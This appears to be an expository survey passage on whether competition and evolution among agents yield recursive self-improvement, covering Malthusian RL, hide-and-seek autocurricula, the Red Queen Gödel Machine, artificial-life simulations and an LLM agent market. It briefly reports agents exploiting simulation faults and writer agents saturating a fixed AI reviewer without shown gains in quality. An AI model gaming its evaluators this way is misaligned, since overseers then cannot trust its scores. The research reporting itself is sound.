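The algorithm runs many copies of a small game world, called islands. Its K agents are divided equally among L species, and all members of a species share one neural network, so what one member learns changes the behaviour of every other member. Before each episode (one play of the game), the algorithm assigns each member to island i with probability μ(i). After the episode, it uses the members' experience to update the shared network and their rewards to update μ.

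Let φ_i be the average total reward that members of the species earned on island i, or zero if none of them were there. The algorithm keeps a weight w_i for each island and sets μ(i) = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j), so a higher weight brings more members. The weights then change according to

w ← w + α Σ_i ∇μ(i) (φ_i − η log μ(i)).

Here ∇μ(i) is the change in the weights that raises μ(i) fastest, α is the speed of migration, and η determines how strongly the rule spreads the species out. The rule is easier to read with the gradient worked out. If F_i stands for the expression in brackets and F̄ for its average over the species, then

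change in w_i = α μ(i) (F_i − F̄).

Members therefore move towards islands where the species earns more than its own average. The η term is largest where the species is rare, so it keeps a few members on poor islands. If earnings stayed constant, members would stop moving once μ(i) was proportional to e^(φ_i/η). With η = 1.5, the value in the first experiment, an island where members earned 1.5 more than on another would end up with about 2.7 times as many members. In practice earnings change, because the newcomers interfere with each other.

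### Clams that have to swim

In the first experiment, a game called Clamity, each agent is a clam larva on a 36-by-60 grid. A larva can swim or settle at any time. Once it settles, it grows a shell and filters food until the episode ends, but it can't move again. Patches of extra nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start. Clams whose shells touch become unhealthy and earn no reward.

An agent that learns alone has little chance of finding the patches. An episode lasts 250 steps, so a larva that settles at step 20 feeds for 230 steps and one that settles at step 1 feeds for 249. Settling a step earlier always brings slightly more reward, so the larva learns to settle earlier and earlier until it settles immediately. To reach a patch, it would have to swim in one direction for several steps while nothing changed in the 15-by-15 window it can see.

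Crowding reverses the reward gradient. The larvae all start close together, so those that settle immediately touch their neighbours and get no reward. A larva does better by swimming a little further than the others, and as the others also learn to swim further, some larvae eventually reach the patches.

An agent's score on a crowded island depends on its neighbours, so it is a poor measure of skill. Leibo and colleagues therefore gave each species an extra island where one member played alone, and reported only the results from that island. It supplied very little of the training, since 960 members of the species were learning on the crowded islands at the same time. Species trained under crowding learned to swim to the patches and did so even when alone. The same algorithm with the same settings never found the patches when it trained only on solitary islands. With a curiosity bonus, it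 occasionally found them, mostly early in training, but too rarely to affect the smoothed reward curve.

To test whether crowding alone was enough, the team also trained agents in a fixed population of 32, roughly the number at which the best islands settled in most runs. These agents found the patches too, though apparently less consistently, and later went back to settling at once. A crowd is therefore enough for agents to discover the patches, but a changing population seems to make the discovery more reliable and help agents retain it. The comparison slightly favors the fixed population, because the researchers learned that 32 was a good number from the runs in which the population could change.

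*Neural MMO* (2019), a study of agents in a larger game world, provides separate evidence that crowding encourages exploration. Agents covered more of the map when there were more of them. When the researchers added populations, each tended to specialise in its own region.

### Four species do better than one

Leibo and colleagues use a second game, Allelopathy, to test whether changing populations also help specialists to develop. Agents eat two types of shrub, and each type suppresses the growth of the other nearby. The reward per shrub increases as an agent keeps eating the same type, up to a maximum of 250, and drops back to 1 when it switches. If the reward rises by one each time, twenty shrubs of the same type yield a total of 210, while twenty of alternating types yield 20. Specialists in different types also help each other, because eating one type leaves more room for the other to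 grow.

The team placed 960 agents on 60 islands, either as one species or as four species of 240. The four species earned more than the single species, both in total and per agent. The largest islands ended up with the same population in both conditions, but they filled more slowly with four species, and earnings per agent stayed higher while they filled.

A single species has to store both diets in one network. It also needs a rule for which member follows which diet, such as "eat type A if you are standing on the left", which is hard to learn when agents see only part of the map. Separate species avoid this problem. A species that happens to eat slightly more of type A gets better at eating it, and migration adjusts the number of agents in each role. The result was similar in a variant where type A was more common but gave a reward of at most 8 per shrub. Specialists in type B were then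 much better off, although each kind of specialist still benefited from the other's presence.

### Escape from a poor solution, or compounding improvement?

Researchers usually assume that an agent must give up the reward of its best known action to try something new. Leibo and colleagues call their alternative "exploration by exploitation". The agent always does what currently seems best, and reaches new situations because other agents keep changing what is best. It needs neither curiosity nor an aim of improving itself. Omohundro's argument for self-improvement as an instrumental goal does not apply to these small networks, which only choose moves in a grid. However, the learning procedure in the outer loop is designed to raise reward, so the system lacks only the aim of becoming better at improving.

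The agents become more capable in Clamity, but nothing indicates that their gains compound. They move from a poor solution to the best one, and then have nothing more to learn from the game. Researchers could test for recursion by putting the trained species and an untrained one into a new game with the same crowding and seeing which learned faster, but Leibo and colleagues did not make this comparison.

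Allelopathy contains a feedback loop. When one species starts to specialise in shrub type A, specialising in type B becomes more rewarding for another species, and this in turn strengthens the first specialisation. Improvement may therefore be recursive for a while, but there are only two types of shrub, so the loop ends once each species eats only one type.

The algorithm also does not let total resources grow. Biological populations can grow exponentially until the environment stops them, but a program that did the same would use more and more computing power. The team therefore kept the total number of agents constant, a rule it called "conservation of compute", so a useful discovery never gives the agents as a whole more processor time. A species can grow on one island only if it shrinks on others, which makes the process more like migration than population growth.

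In human history, by contrast, discoveries did allow populations to grow. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a growing population puts pressure on resources, and the pressure prompts innovations. People copy the innovations that help them survive, so the population grows further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. Malthusian reinforcement learning has the pressure and, because of the shared networks, very fast copying, but its total population cannot grow. The fixed total may therefore hide a loop that would appear in a growing population. But growth alone would not be enough, because a game with one best solution would still run out of things to discover.

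Some of the same researchers were later cautious about their method. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) wrote that the search driven by population pressure "is not unbounded". This search depends on competition and often fails to reach solutions that require cooperation. They concluded that multi-agent algorithms at the time "still fail at compounding innovation".

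### Rivals as a source of harder tasks

Any fixed task limits what an agent can learn from it. The *Autocurricula* essay illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and a player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. With a second player who places white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The rules for placing black stones are almost the same, but the player now faces a new problem each time the opponent improves.

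An opponent of similar strength also keeps the problems at a useful difficulty. A beginner playing only against a grandmaster loses every game and gets no reward to learn from, while one playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time. Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of tasks that competing or cooperating agents create for each other.

In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), small teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earned a point whenever no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to wait for the first 40 per cent of each episode. The agents got no reward for using objects, yet their strategies went through six stages.

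| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes played, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run and seekers chase | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb in with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes first | later |

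The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride on boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, so rivalry also led them to find faults in the environment. The new behaviours in stages 2 to 5 took 25, 75, 10 and 270 million further episodes, which shows no sign of compounding, although the comparison is rough because the stages are not equal steps in capability. Baker and colleagues described the space of strategies as "inherently bounded" and thought a seventh stage unlikely.

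The researchers also tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped agents learn other tasks, which is close to a direct test of recursion. They compared these agents with agents that had no earlier training and agents trained with a bonus for exploration. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three of five tasks, including two that required them to remember places they had visited. They did slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than the agents with no earlier training, even though the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Skills learned through rivalry can therefore speed up some later learning, but the effect was small and did not extend even to shelter building, which closely resembled the original game.

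### When rivalry goes in circles

New opponents do not guarantee harder problems. Suppose strategy B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents that train only against the latest champion can move from A to B to C and back to A. Each champion beats the previous one, which looks like steady progress, but the fourth is the same as the first. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that two-player contests with a winner and a loser tend to end this way, because highly skilled players have only a few strategies left and these beat each other in a circle. Population sizes can also rise and fall indefinitely without any gain in skill.

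One remedy is to make each new agent compete against many earlier ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A language model rewrote the warriors, and a search procedure kept the best fighters. Warriors that evolved against one fixed opponent were narrow specialists, and on average each beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of 294 human-written warriors. When the opponents changed from round to round, later warriors did better against programs they had never faced. Training against all previous champions instead of only the latest one reduced three-way cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent. The warriors' behaviour still changed less with each round, in part because each new champion made up a smaller share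 of the opposition.

Language models can also create tasks for each other. In one common arrangement, a "proposer" writes problems and a "solver" learns to answer them, and the proposer is rewarded most for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The problems could in principle keep getting harder, but according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), these methods improve quickly at first and often collapse after a few rounds, because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problems stopped becoming usefully different early in training, at about the time the solver's progress levelled off. Standard measures of variety did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a form of cycling in which the proposer varies its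 problems within each batch but returns to the same kinds in later batches.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study of when such training avoids collapse. The training needs a filter on the data that enters it and a reward tied to some outside check. If either fails, the training usually collapses.

### A test that improves with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) combines harder tests with an outside check. The name refers to a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals, as the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* has to run to stay in the same place. A self-improving agent keeps only changes that raise its test score, so it cannot get better in ways that the test does not detect. Alex Iacob, the first author, gave this as the motive for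 the work in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge announcement from July 2026.

Unlike the clams, these agents have an explicit goal of self-improvement. A language-model "meta-agent" is told to improve any part of the code, including its own prompts and tools. The experiments are useful here only for what they show about a changing test.

The system keeps an archive of code versions. Each version has agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge the results. The scarce resource is a budget of evaluations and model calls, and a fixed search procedure allocates more of it to versions whose descendants have done well. During each phase, one evaluator stays unchanged and grades all the work. At checkpoints, another evaluator can replace it by agreeing better with an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. The system then deletes the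 old evaluator's scores. In some runs, new evaluators also get credit for rejecting AI-written work that their predecessor accepted.

In a run where the paper reviewer never changed, the writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer tell better papers from worse ones. The main experiments compared the full system with a similar one whose evaluators stayed fixed.

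| Measure | Changing evaluator | Fixed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 unseen programming tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, 166 unseen programming tasks | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Acceptance of papers by four automated reviewers | 38.8% | 21.8% |

The differences in programming are small, at two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. It is also doubtful that a harder test caused the DeepSWE result, because the best programming agent appeared after three replacements of the code reviewer, and all three new reviewers accepted more than 80 per cent of the faulty patches they saw. Iacob and colleagues suggest instead that work on the programmer or the reviewer could improve the other, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes in that run affected parts the two shared.

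The evidence from paper writing is stronger. With a longer search, acceptance rose to 40.5 per cent. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same run as the writers, but with that reviewer excluded, the table still shows 42 per cent against about 26. However, no human experts judged the papers, so they may have become more convincing to AI reviewers without becoming better science.

On DeepSWE, the full system kept finding better programming agents after the fixed-evaluator system had stopped. The team did not run a comparison like the MetaRSI-v1 test, so it is unknown whether the meta-agent also became better at making improvements. The University of Cambridge calls the work preliminary.

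The anchor also sets a new limit on improvement. If evaluators compete only on their exact anchor scores, each replacement has to get at least one more example right, so an anchor with 100 equally weighted examples allows at most 100 replacements. A poor anchor would let the evaluators drift. Because even a good one holds them to its own standard, Iacob and colleagues expect gains beyond that standard to require additional objectives, such as rejecting work that an earlier evaluator wrongly accepted.

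## Simulated evolution without any reward

Malthusian reinforcement learning still rewards and trains its agents. Evolution needs only programs that copy themselves with occasional errors in a space too small for all the copies. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers, have run such systems for decades. These systems show how far competition can raise capability when no one has set capability as a goal.

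### Programs that compete for processor time

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of small self-copying programs. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space.

Each run starts with one 80-instruction program that Ray wrote by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program. The system occasionally flips a random bit, in memory or during copying. A routine called the slicer gives every program a short turn on the processor. Once memory is 80 per cent full, another routine, the reaper, starts removing programs, mostly those that are old or have caused many errors. Ray set no other rule about which programs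 should survive.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program miscalculate where it ended, so its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the copying routine. These parasites could reproduce only by executing a neighbour's copying routine, which Tierra allows. Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites later spread, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then appeared, which captured the parasites' processor time, used it to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction.

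Each new kind of program becomes part of the environment of all the others. Ray therefore thought that increases in complexity and diversity might lead to further increases, which would be recursive improvement without a goal. There was some evidence for the part about diversity. When Ray put hosts of 20 different sizes into one memory without mutation, 8 sizes remained after 30 million instructions. With a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

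The best-measured gain was in copying. When every program got an equal turn regardless of its length, selection favoured short programs. The shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, whereas the ancestor needed 839, so the same processor time produced 5.75 times as many births. This feeds back on evolution because each birth is another chance of a useful mutation. Yet every run reached a minimum length, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and got no shorter however long Ray let it continue. By then the population was producing new variants faster than ever, but there were almost no improvements left to find.

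Shorter code also does not mean greater capability. The 22-instruction program copies itself, as its ancestor did, and the parasite is shorter than its host because it has lost an ability. Ray wrote that these programs "do no useful work". The most impressive product of a long run was a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. It spent 6 cycles on each instruction, down from 10, but this was only a better way to copy itself, which is all that any Tierran program does.

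The pressure to be short may have been the cause. Ray also ran Tierra with processor time proportional to program length, which removed the penalty for being long. Lengths stayed in the eighties for hundreds of millions of executed instructions or more, then jumped to between 400 and 800. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured whether the programs in such a run became more complex as well as longer. The measure roughly estimates how many of a program's instructions affect its interactions with other programs. Lengths reached 526, but complexity did not rise. The 80-instruction ancestor scored about 70, while a later program of 397 instructions scored about 34, so most of the later program's instructions had no effect on what it did.

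### Paying programs for useful work

In Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, programs also copy themselves and compete for space, but the system rewards them with extra processor time for performing computations that the designer has chosen. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) used a version that rewards logical functions such as AND, which takes at least nine instructions in the right order. A program that performs a rewarded function gets twice as many processor cycles, so it usually copies itself sooner.

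With such rewards, complexity does increase over time, as Standish acknowledged. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced how this happens. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier ones, some of which had been harmful when they appeared. But the designer chose the functions and set the reward for each, so Avida's outer loop is designed to make programs more capable, even though the programs themselves have no such aim.

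A recent system from Google shows more precisely how one gain can make others possible. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a memory with about half a million random 32-byte programs, none designed to copy itself. The system pairs programs, joins their code and runs it, which can by chance copy one program over the other. Programs that correctly compute an assigned polynomial, such as a quadratic, are paired more often.

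The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the population could compute fewer polynomials. Later a copier evolved that needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks rose only after this compact copier began to spread, so an improvement in copying had widened the range of later improvements. But when Cicala and colleagues made copying automatic, populations solved more of the hard tasks than before, so the compact copier had mostly removed an obstacle that the need to copy had created.

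### A world with neither tasks nor scores

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed the rewards and made the world far larger. Their agents live on a grid of land and water with up to 1,024 cells on each side, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000. Each agent has its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights (adjustable numbers) and no memory. The network uses the agent's sensor readings to select an action: rest, move, eat, attack or reproduce.

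Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. The water returns to the ground and flows downhill, but the energy is lost. New energy grows slowly on biomass that lies in the open. The total amount of biomass never changes. Every agent's body contains a fixed amount, so an agent has to gather enough for a second body before it can reproduce.

A child appears directly behind its parent, with some of the parent's resources and a copy of the parent's network. The simulator adds a small random number to every weight in the copy, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. Nothing else changes a network, so no agent learns during its life. An agent dies when its health points reach zero, which can happen because it has run out of a resource, another agent has attacked it, or it has taken damage that increases with age. The resources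 it carried stay in the cell where it died, and its killer can eat them.

The researchers varied the terrain, the size of the world, the starting number of agents and the agents' sensors. All agents sensed their own condition and the resources in their cell. Some also had a compass, and others had a compass and a view of the 7-by-7 patch around them. Most conditions had four runs, each lasting two million steps or until the population died out.

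### Trips between food and water

In the terrain called Beach, agents at first multiply in the water. Occasionally one wanders ashore, fails to find its way back and dies, leaving its biomass on land. These deaths gradually deplete the food in the water. In a typical run without compasses, almost all the biomass was on land by step 125,000, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

The population with compasses also shrank at first. In one run, at about step 150,000, some agents began to walk inland, eat and return to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and they count it whenever the free biomass on land falls by at least 10 per cent from its peak.

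| Cells per side | With compass: mining | With compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 of 4 runs | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Agents with compasses also mined in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. They mined in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four beside a lake, where no such simple rule works.

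A second set of experiments took place in open ocean, where agents could attack. Each attack killed every agent in the 3-by-3 square in front of the attacker. The table gives averages over each run.

| Cells per side | Population with vision | Population without vision | Kills per attack with vision | Kills per attack without vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
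| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Agents with vision moved less and ate more than blind agents, and the same world supported more of them. Their population advantage grew from 1.3-fold in the smallest of these worlds to 2.8-fold in the largest. Population is a fair measure of foraging skill here because the supply of biomass is fixed, so a larger population must be getting more out of it. Kills per attack is less reliable because blind agents sometimes crowd into clusters, where a single attack can kill several of them without skillful aim.

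Skill at attacking can also help an agent while harming the population. In the original setting, better fighters gained a larger share of the population's biomass. When the researchers halved the damage of an attack, agents attacked less and spent more time foraging, and populations grew and held more of the available biomass.

### What a larger world adds

Four runs per condition is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 more on the Beach terrain, in worlds of 128 and 512 cells per side. At any given time, mining was about six times as likely to emerge in the larger world, and extinction was about 1/25 as likely. A compass made mining about 35 times as likely to emerge.

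By a rough estimate, the larger world makes discoveries no faster than its size would predict, and perhaps more slowly, so the sixfold increase doesn't suggest that large worlds are more inventive. The larger world has sixteen times the area and room for about sixteen times as many agents. If sixteen small worlds ran side by side, the first discovery among them would come at sixteen times the rate of a single small world.

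Its advantage seems to come afterwards. The researchers compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones. Each set had the same total area and starting number of agents. Mining emerged in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. They conclude that size changes the dynamics and doesn't just average out chance. A simpler possible explanation is that a useful mutation can spread to everyone in a connected world, whereas in a small isolated one it often disappears with the population that produced it.

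The initial food supply affected the populations more than the initial number of agents did. In a world of 256 cells per side, populations that began with 128 agents and with 8,192 reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps and went on to mine equally often. But when half of the cells contained biomass at the start, the population peaked at 5,353 on average, compared with 1,608 when a sixteenth did. Mining also developed more consistently in worlds with more biomass, and populations there went extinct less often.

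More food does not always bring stability. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier simulated a smaller world of this kind, where food spreads from existing food, in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023). In three of five runs, the population collapsed after several generations. In one run where the population survived, some agents evolved to stay beside a patch of food and leave part of it to regrow, though they ate more when rivals were nearby.

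### Do the gains speed up later gains?

Bejjani's worlds come closer than any earlier case to improvement without an aim. The scarce resources are water, energy and biomass, which go to whichever agent reaches them first or kills their owner. The founding networks have random weights, but their descendants can cross a beach and return, so capability rises. The agents have no objective, and no outer loop scores them. The researchers chose the terrains and sensors and made gathering resources somewhat harder than searching for a single food, but no rule rewards mining.

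It is less clear whether the improvement is recursive. One plausible feedback loop is that mining returns stranded biomass to circulation, which supports more agents, who have more children and therefore more mutations. The food-supply experiments support the links from biomass to population and from population to discovery. But the loop cannot run for long, because the total biomass is fixed. Sighted agents in the 512-cell ocean already held 37 per cent of it, so a population of similar agents could grow at most about 2.7-fold before using it all. In the example run with compasses, the beach was cleared a tenth of the way through, and the population changed only in minor ways after that.

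No lineage could improve the process of mutation either, because the simulator fixes the size of mutations. Mining emerged in at least three of four runs when the standard deviation of mutations was between 0.006 and about 0.079, while populations at 0.003 and 0.3 died out. A lineage that could tune its own mutations might have adapted faster.

Bejjani and colleagues' measurements don't show whether later evolution was faster. Replay experiments could test this. Researchers save a population at several points in its history, restart evolution many times from each, and compare how often a particular outcome follows (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026, *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*). Biologists first did this with frozen samples of the bacterium *E. coli*, and found that later samples were more likely to evolve the ability to feed on citrate.

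For the grid worlds, one could save agents at the start, at step 500,000 and at step 1,000,000, release equal numbers of each into identical new worlds, and measure how long each group takes to acquire a new behaviour. No group should be able to perform the behaviour when released, since an existing skill would look like faster evolution. If the later groups took less and less time, their gains would be speeding up further gains. The team would have to save the populations during the original run, because small rounding differences on graphics processors prevent an exact repeat. Rising performance could not replace this test, because in Ferguson and Lalejini's example a population's chance of eventually solving a problem sometimes rose without a matching rise in its fitness.

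Kumawat and colleagues made a closely related measurement in Avida. They let programs evolve for about 30,000 generations while the environment switched between two lists of rewarded functions, every 30 generations on average. They took the most common program from each population and generated all of its single and double mutants, more than three million in all. Typically, about 45,800 of these mutants were perfectly suited to the other list, compared with one after evolution under a single unchanging list.

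The switching also made adaptation faster. After a switch, successful lineages typically matched the new list within 3 time units, less than a third of a generation. They took 19 time units when switches came a tenth as often. When the researchers allowed mutation rates to evolve, the rates rose under the same intermediate pace of switching, which helped programs adapt to entirely new environments. Selection can therefore make evolution faster without any program aiming at it. However, the programs did not evolve this supply of suitable mutants in a constant environment, and random environmental changes did not significantly increase it. Competition alone was not enough, because the environment also had to keep changing in a way that past evolution could prepare for. The experimenters supplied those changes.

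### Why simulated evolution levels off

Even a lineage that adapts quickly can run out of new adaptations, as the clams did. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms with no built-in limit. Researchers have not fully agreed on a definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes. Biological evolution looks open-ended over geological time. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that artificial life could not match it and that nobody understood the mechanism well enough to build a system that would.

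A small recent project, *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), tested this directly by removing every performance score from a population of 512 agents and making their survival depend on the physical resources they used. Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs, meaning that a reasonable share of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. But in all seven, the complexity of the agents' traits levelled off at about the same value. Sharma then let agents leave long-lasting chemical marks on their surroundings. Over ten runs, their behaviour was no more complex than in ten control runs, where agents used resources to make marks that had no effect. In the Beach worlds, by contrast, the agents' changes to their surroundings led to a new skill, probably because the biomass they left on land was food.

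Researchers explain the plateaus in several ways. Standish reports the view that Tierra and Avida programs quickly exhaust a simple environment. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws limit how far evolution can go, and plans to let the laws evolve too. Cicala and colleagues attribute the plateau to their programs being limited to 32 bytes and having no way to solve a task together.

Cicala and colleagues also found that the arrangement of problems can matter more than the size of the population. They divided their programs among 32 regions, each with its own polynomial, and let programs from any region meet in 5 per cent of meetings. Solutions to easy polynomials then spread and became starting points for solving harder ones. When the researchers instead set the whole population to work on one polynomial at a time, so that each polynomial had 32 times as many programs, the population solved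 at most 15 of the simplest. Regions with no contact solved only the linear polynomials, and too much contact also worsened the results.

In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, Aaron Walsman, who led the Harvard project, told John (2026) that the team does not yet know whether something as clever as an octopus would need an enormous world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one. The team is now spreading its simulations over many processors to make the grid worlds larger. The polynomial experiments suggest that extra space will help most if it contains different problems, with enough movement between them that a solution to one can become the starting point for solving the next.

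## Economy of Minds: language-model agents that bid, earn and go bankrupt

Programs in simulated evolution can take food, memory or code from one another, but they cannot pay for it. Payment lets selection reward an agent that does only one step of a job, because the agent can earn money from whoever does the next step. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which language-model agents bid for the right to act, pay each other, and disappear when they run out of money.

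### Markets inside computers

The idea goes back to *Markets and Computation*, a 1988 paper by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler. Computers allocated processor time and memory by fixed central rules. Miller and Drexler proposed that a machine's owner instead charge each program for what it used. The program would pass the cost on to the people or programs it served, perhaps with a royalty for its author. To be useful, a program would only have to sell its output for more than its inputs cost. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), recast processor scheduling as an auction.

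In such a market, improving software can be a business. If many people use a slow program, a speculator, itself a program, can spend processor time rewriting it to run faster and take a share of the savings. Speculators that misjudge demand lose their capital, and the others have more to invest. Idle processors would cost almost nothing to rent, so even small improvements would be worth making. Programs might also buy new hardware as an investment, increasing the supply of computing power. The market therefore has all the parts of a feedback loop, since better programs save or buy processor time and some of that time goes into improving programs. Yet according to *Markets and Computation*, the system as a whole will typically have no goals. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) discusses markets, alongside biological ecosystems and EURISKO, as a way to produce systems more competent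 than people can design directly.

In the 1990s, Eric Baum applied the idea to machine learning in a program called the Hayek machine. Its namesake, the economist Friedrich Hayek, had argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. Baum's agents were simple rules that each paired a condition with an action. They accumulated wealth, competed for control and went out of business if they did badly. Baum also found that agents with adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

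### How the market runs a task

Economy of Minds replaces Baum's hand-written rules with prompts. All agents use the same language model, whose weights never change. Each agent has a fixed bid, some virtual money and two prompts, one for deciding when to act and one for deciding what to do. In the mathematics test, a planner proposes the next step, an executor carries it out and a verifier checks it. Each agent can write only 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few to solve a whole problem.

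A task then proceeds as follows.

1. Every agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether its skill applies. Those that answer yes are eligible.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins and takes one action.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the "house", meaning the system.
4. The steps repeat until the task ends, and the last agent to act collects any reward.

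If agent a wins with bid b and the environment pays reward r, its wealth W changes by

W_a ← W_a − b + r,

and the previous winner's wealth rises by b. This payment scheme, known as a bucket brigade, dates from work by John Holland in the 1980s.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier each start with 20 units and bid 2, 5 and 9 respectively. They act in that order, and a correct answer earns 15 units.

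| Agent | Start | Pays | Receives | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | 23 |
| Executor | 20 | 5 to the planner | 9 from the verifier | 24 |
| Verifier | 20 | 9 to the executor | 15 as the reward | 26 |

Only the verifier collects the reward, but all three make a profit. The planner earns 3 because it left the problem in a state that the executor would pay to work on.

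A wrong answer earns nothing, so the verifier is left with 11 while the other two agents still profit. After two wrong answers it has 2, and a third would put it at −7. The system then removes it, restores the others' wealth to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. If no other verifier is eligible, the executor may now act last, paying 5 and getting nothing back if the answer is wrong. Losses can therefore move backward along the chain as profits do, but only after the agents further along have gone bankrupt.

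Agents also pay rent at regular intervals, so one that never acts eventually goes bankrupt too. A prompt generator creates new agents, either by making a changed copy of the richest agent (exploitation) or by rewriting a failed agent's prompt to correct its mistakes (exploration).

The system sets every agent's bid. When a newcomer first becomes eligible, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid and then freezes it, so the newcomer wins its first auction however bad it is. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth. Frozen bids worked best, which is consistent with Baum's finding about adjustable bids.

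Frozen bids can still come to reflect the value of acting. The executor in the example pays 5 and receives 9, so a copy that bids 5.5 can take over its work and still make a profit. Another copy can then bid 6. This continues until bids approach 9, and an agent that bids more than 9 loses money each time it wins. Qi and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*.

V* is the payoff the best possible agent could expect for acting in a given situation, β is the highest bid among the agents that survive there indefinitely, and ε is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. The proof assumes that payoffs don't drift over time and that the generator always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent. It shows that the market can find the best available agent, but not that V* rises, which recursive improvement would require.

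### Means and best results in five tests

The best-known result comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. After training on 100 problems, a population built on the Llama 3.1 8B model scored 57.0 per cent, up from 15.9 per cent at the start. A single agent with the same model and no length limit scored 51.9 per cent. But a table of ablations (experiments that change or remove parts of a system) lists 57.0 as the best result and 43.9 as the mean, which is 8 points below the single agent.

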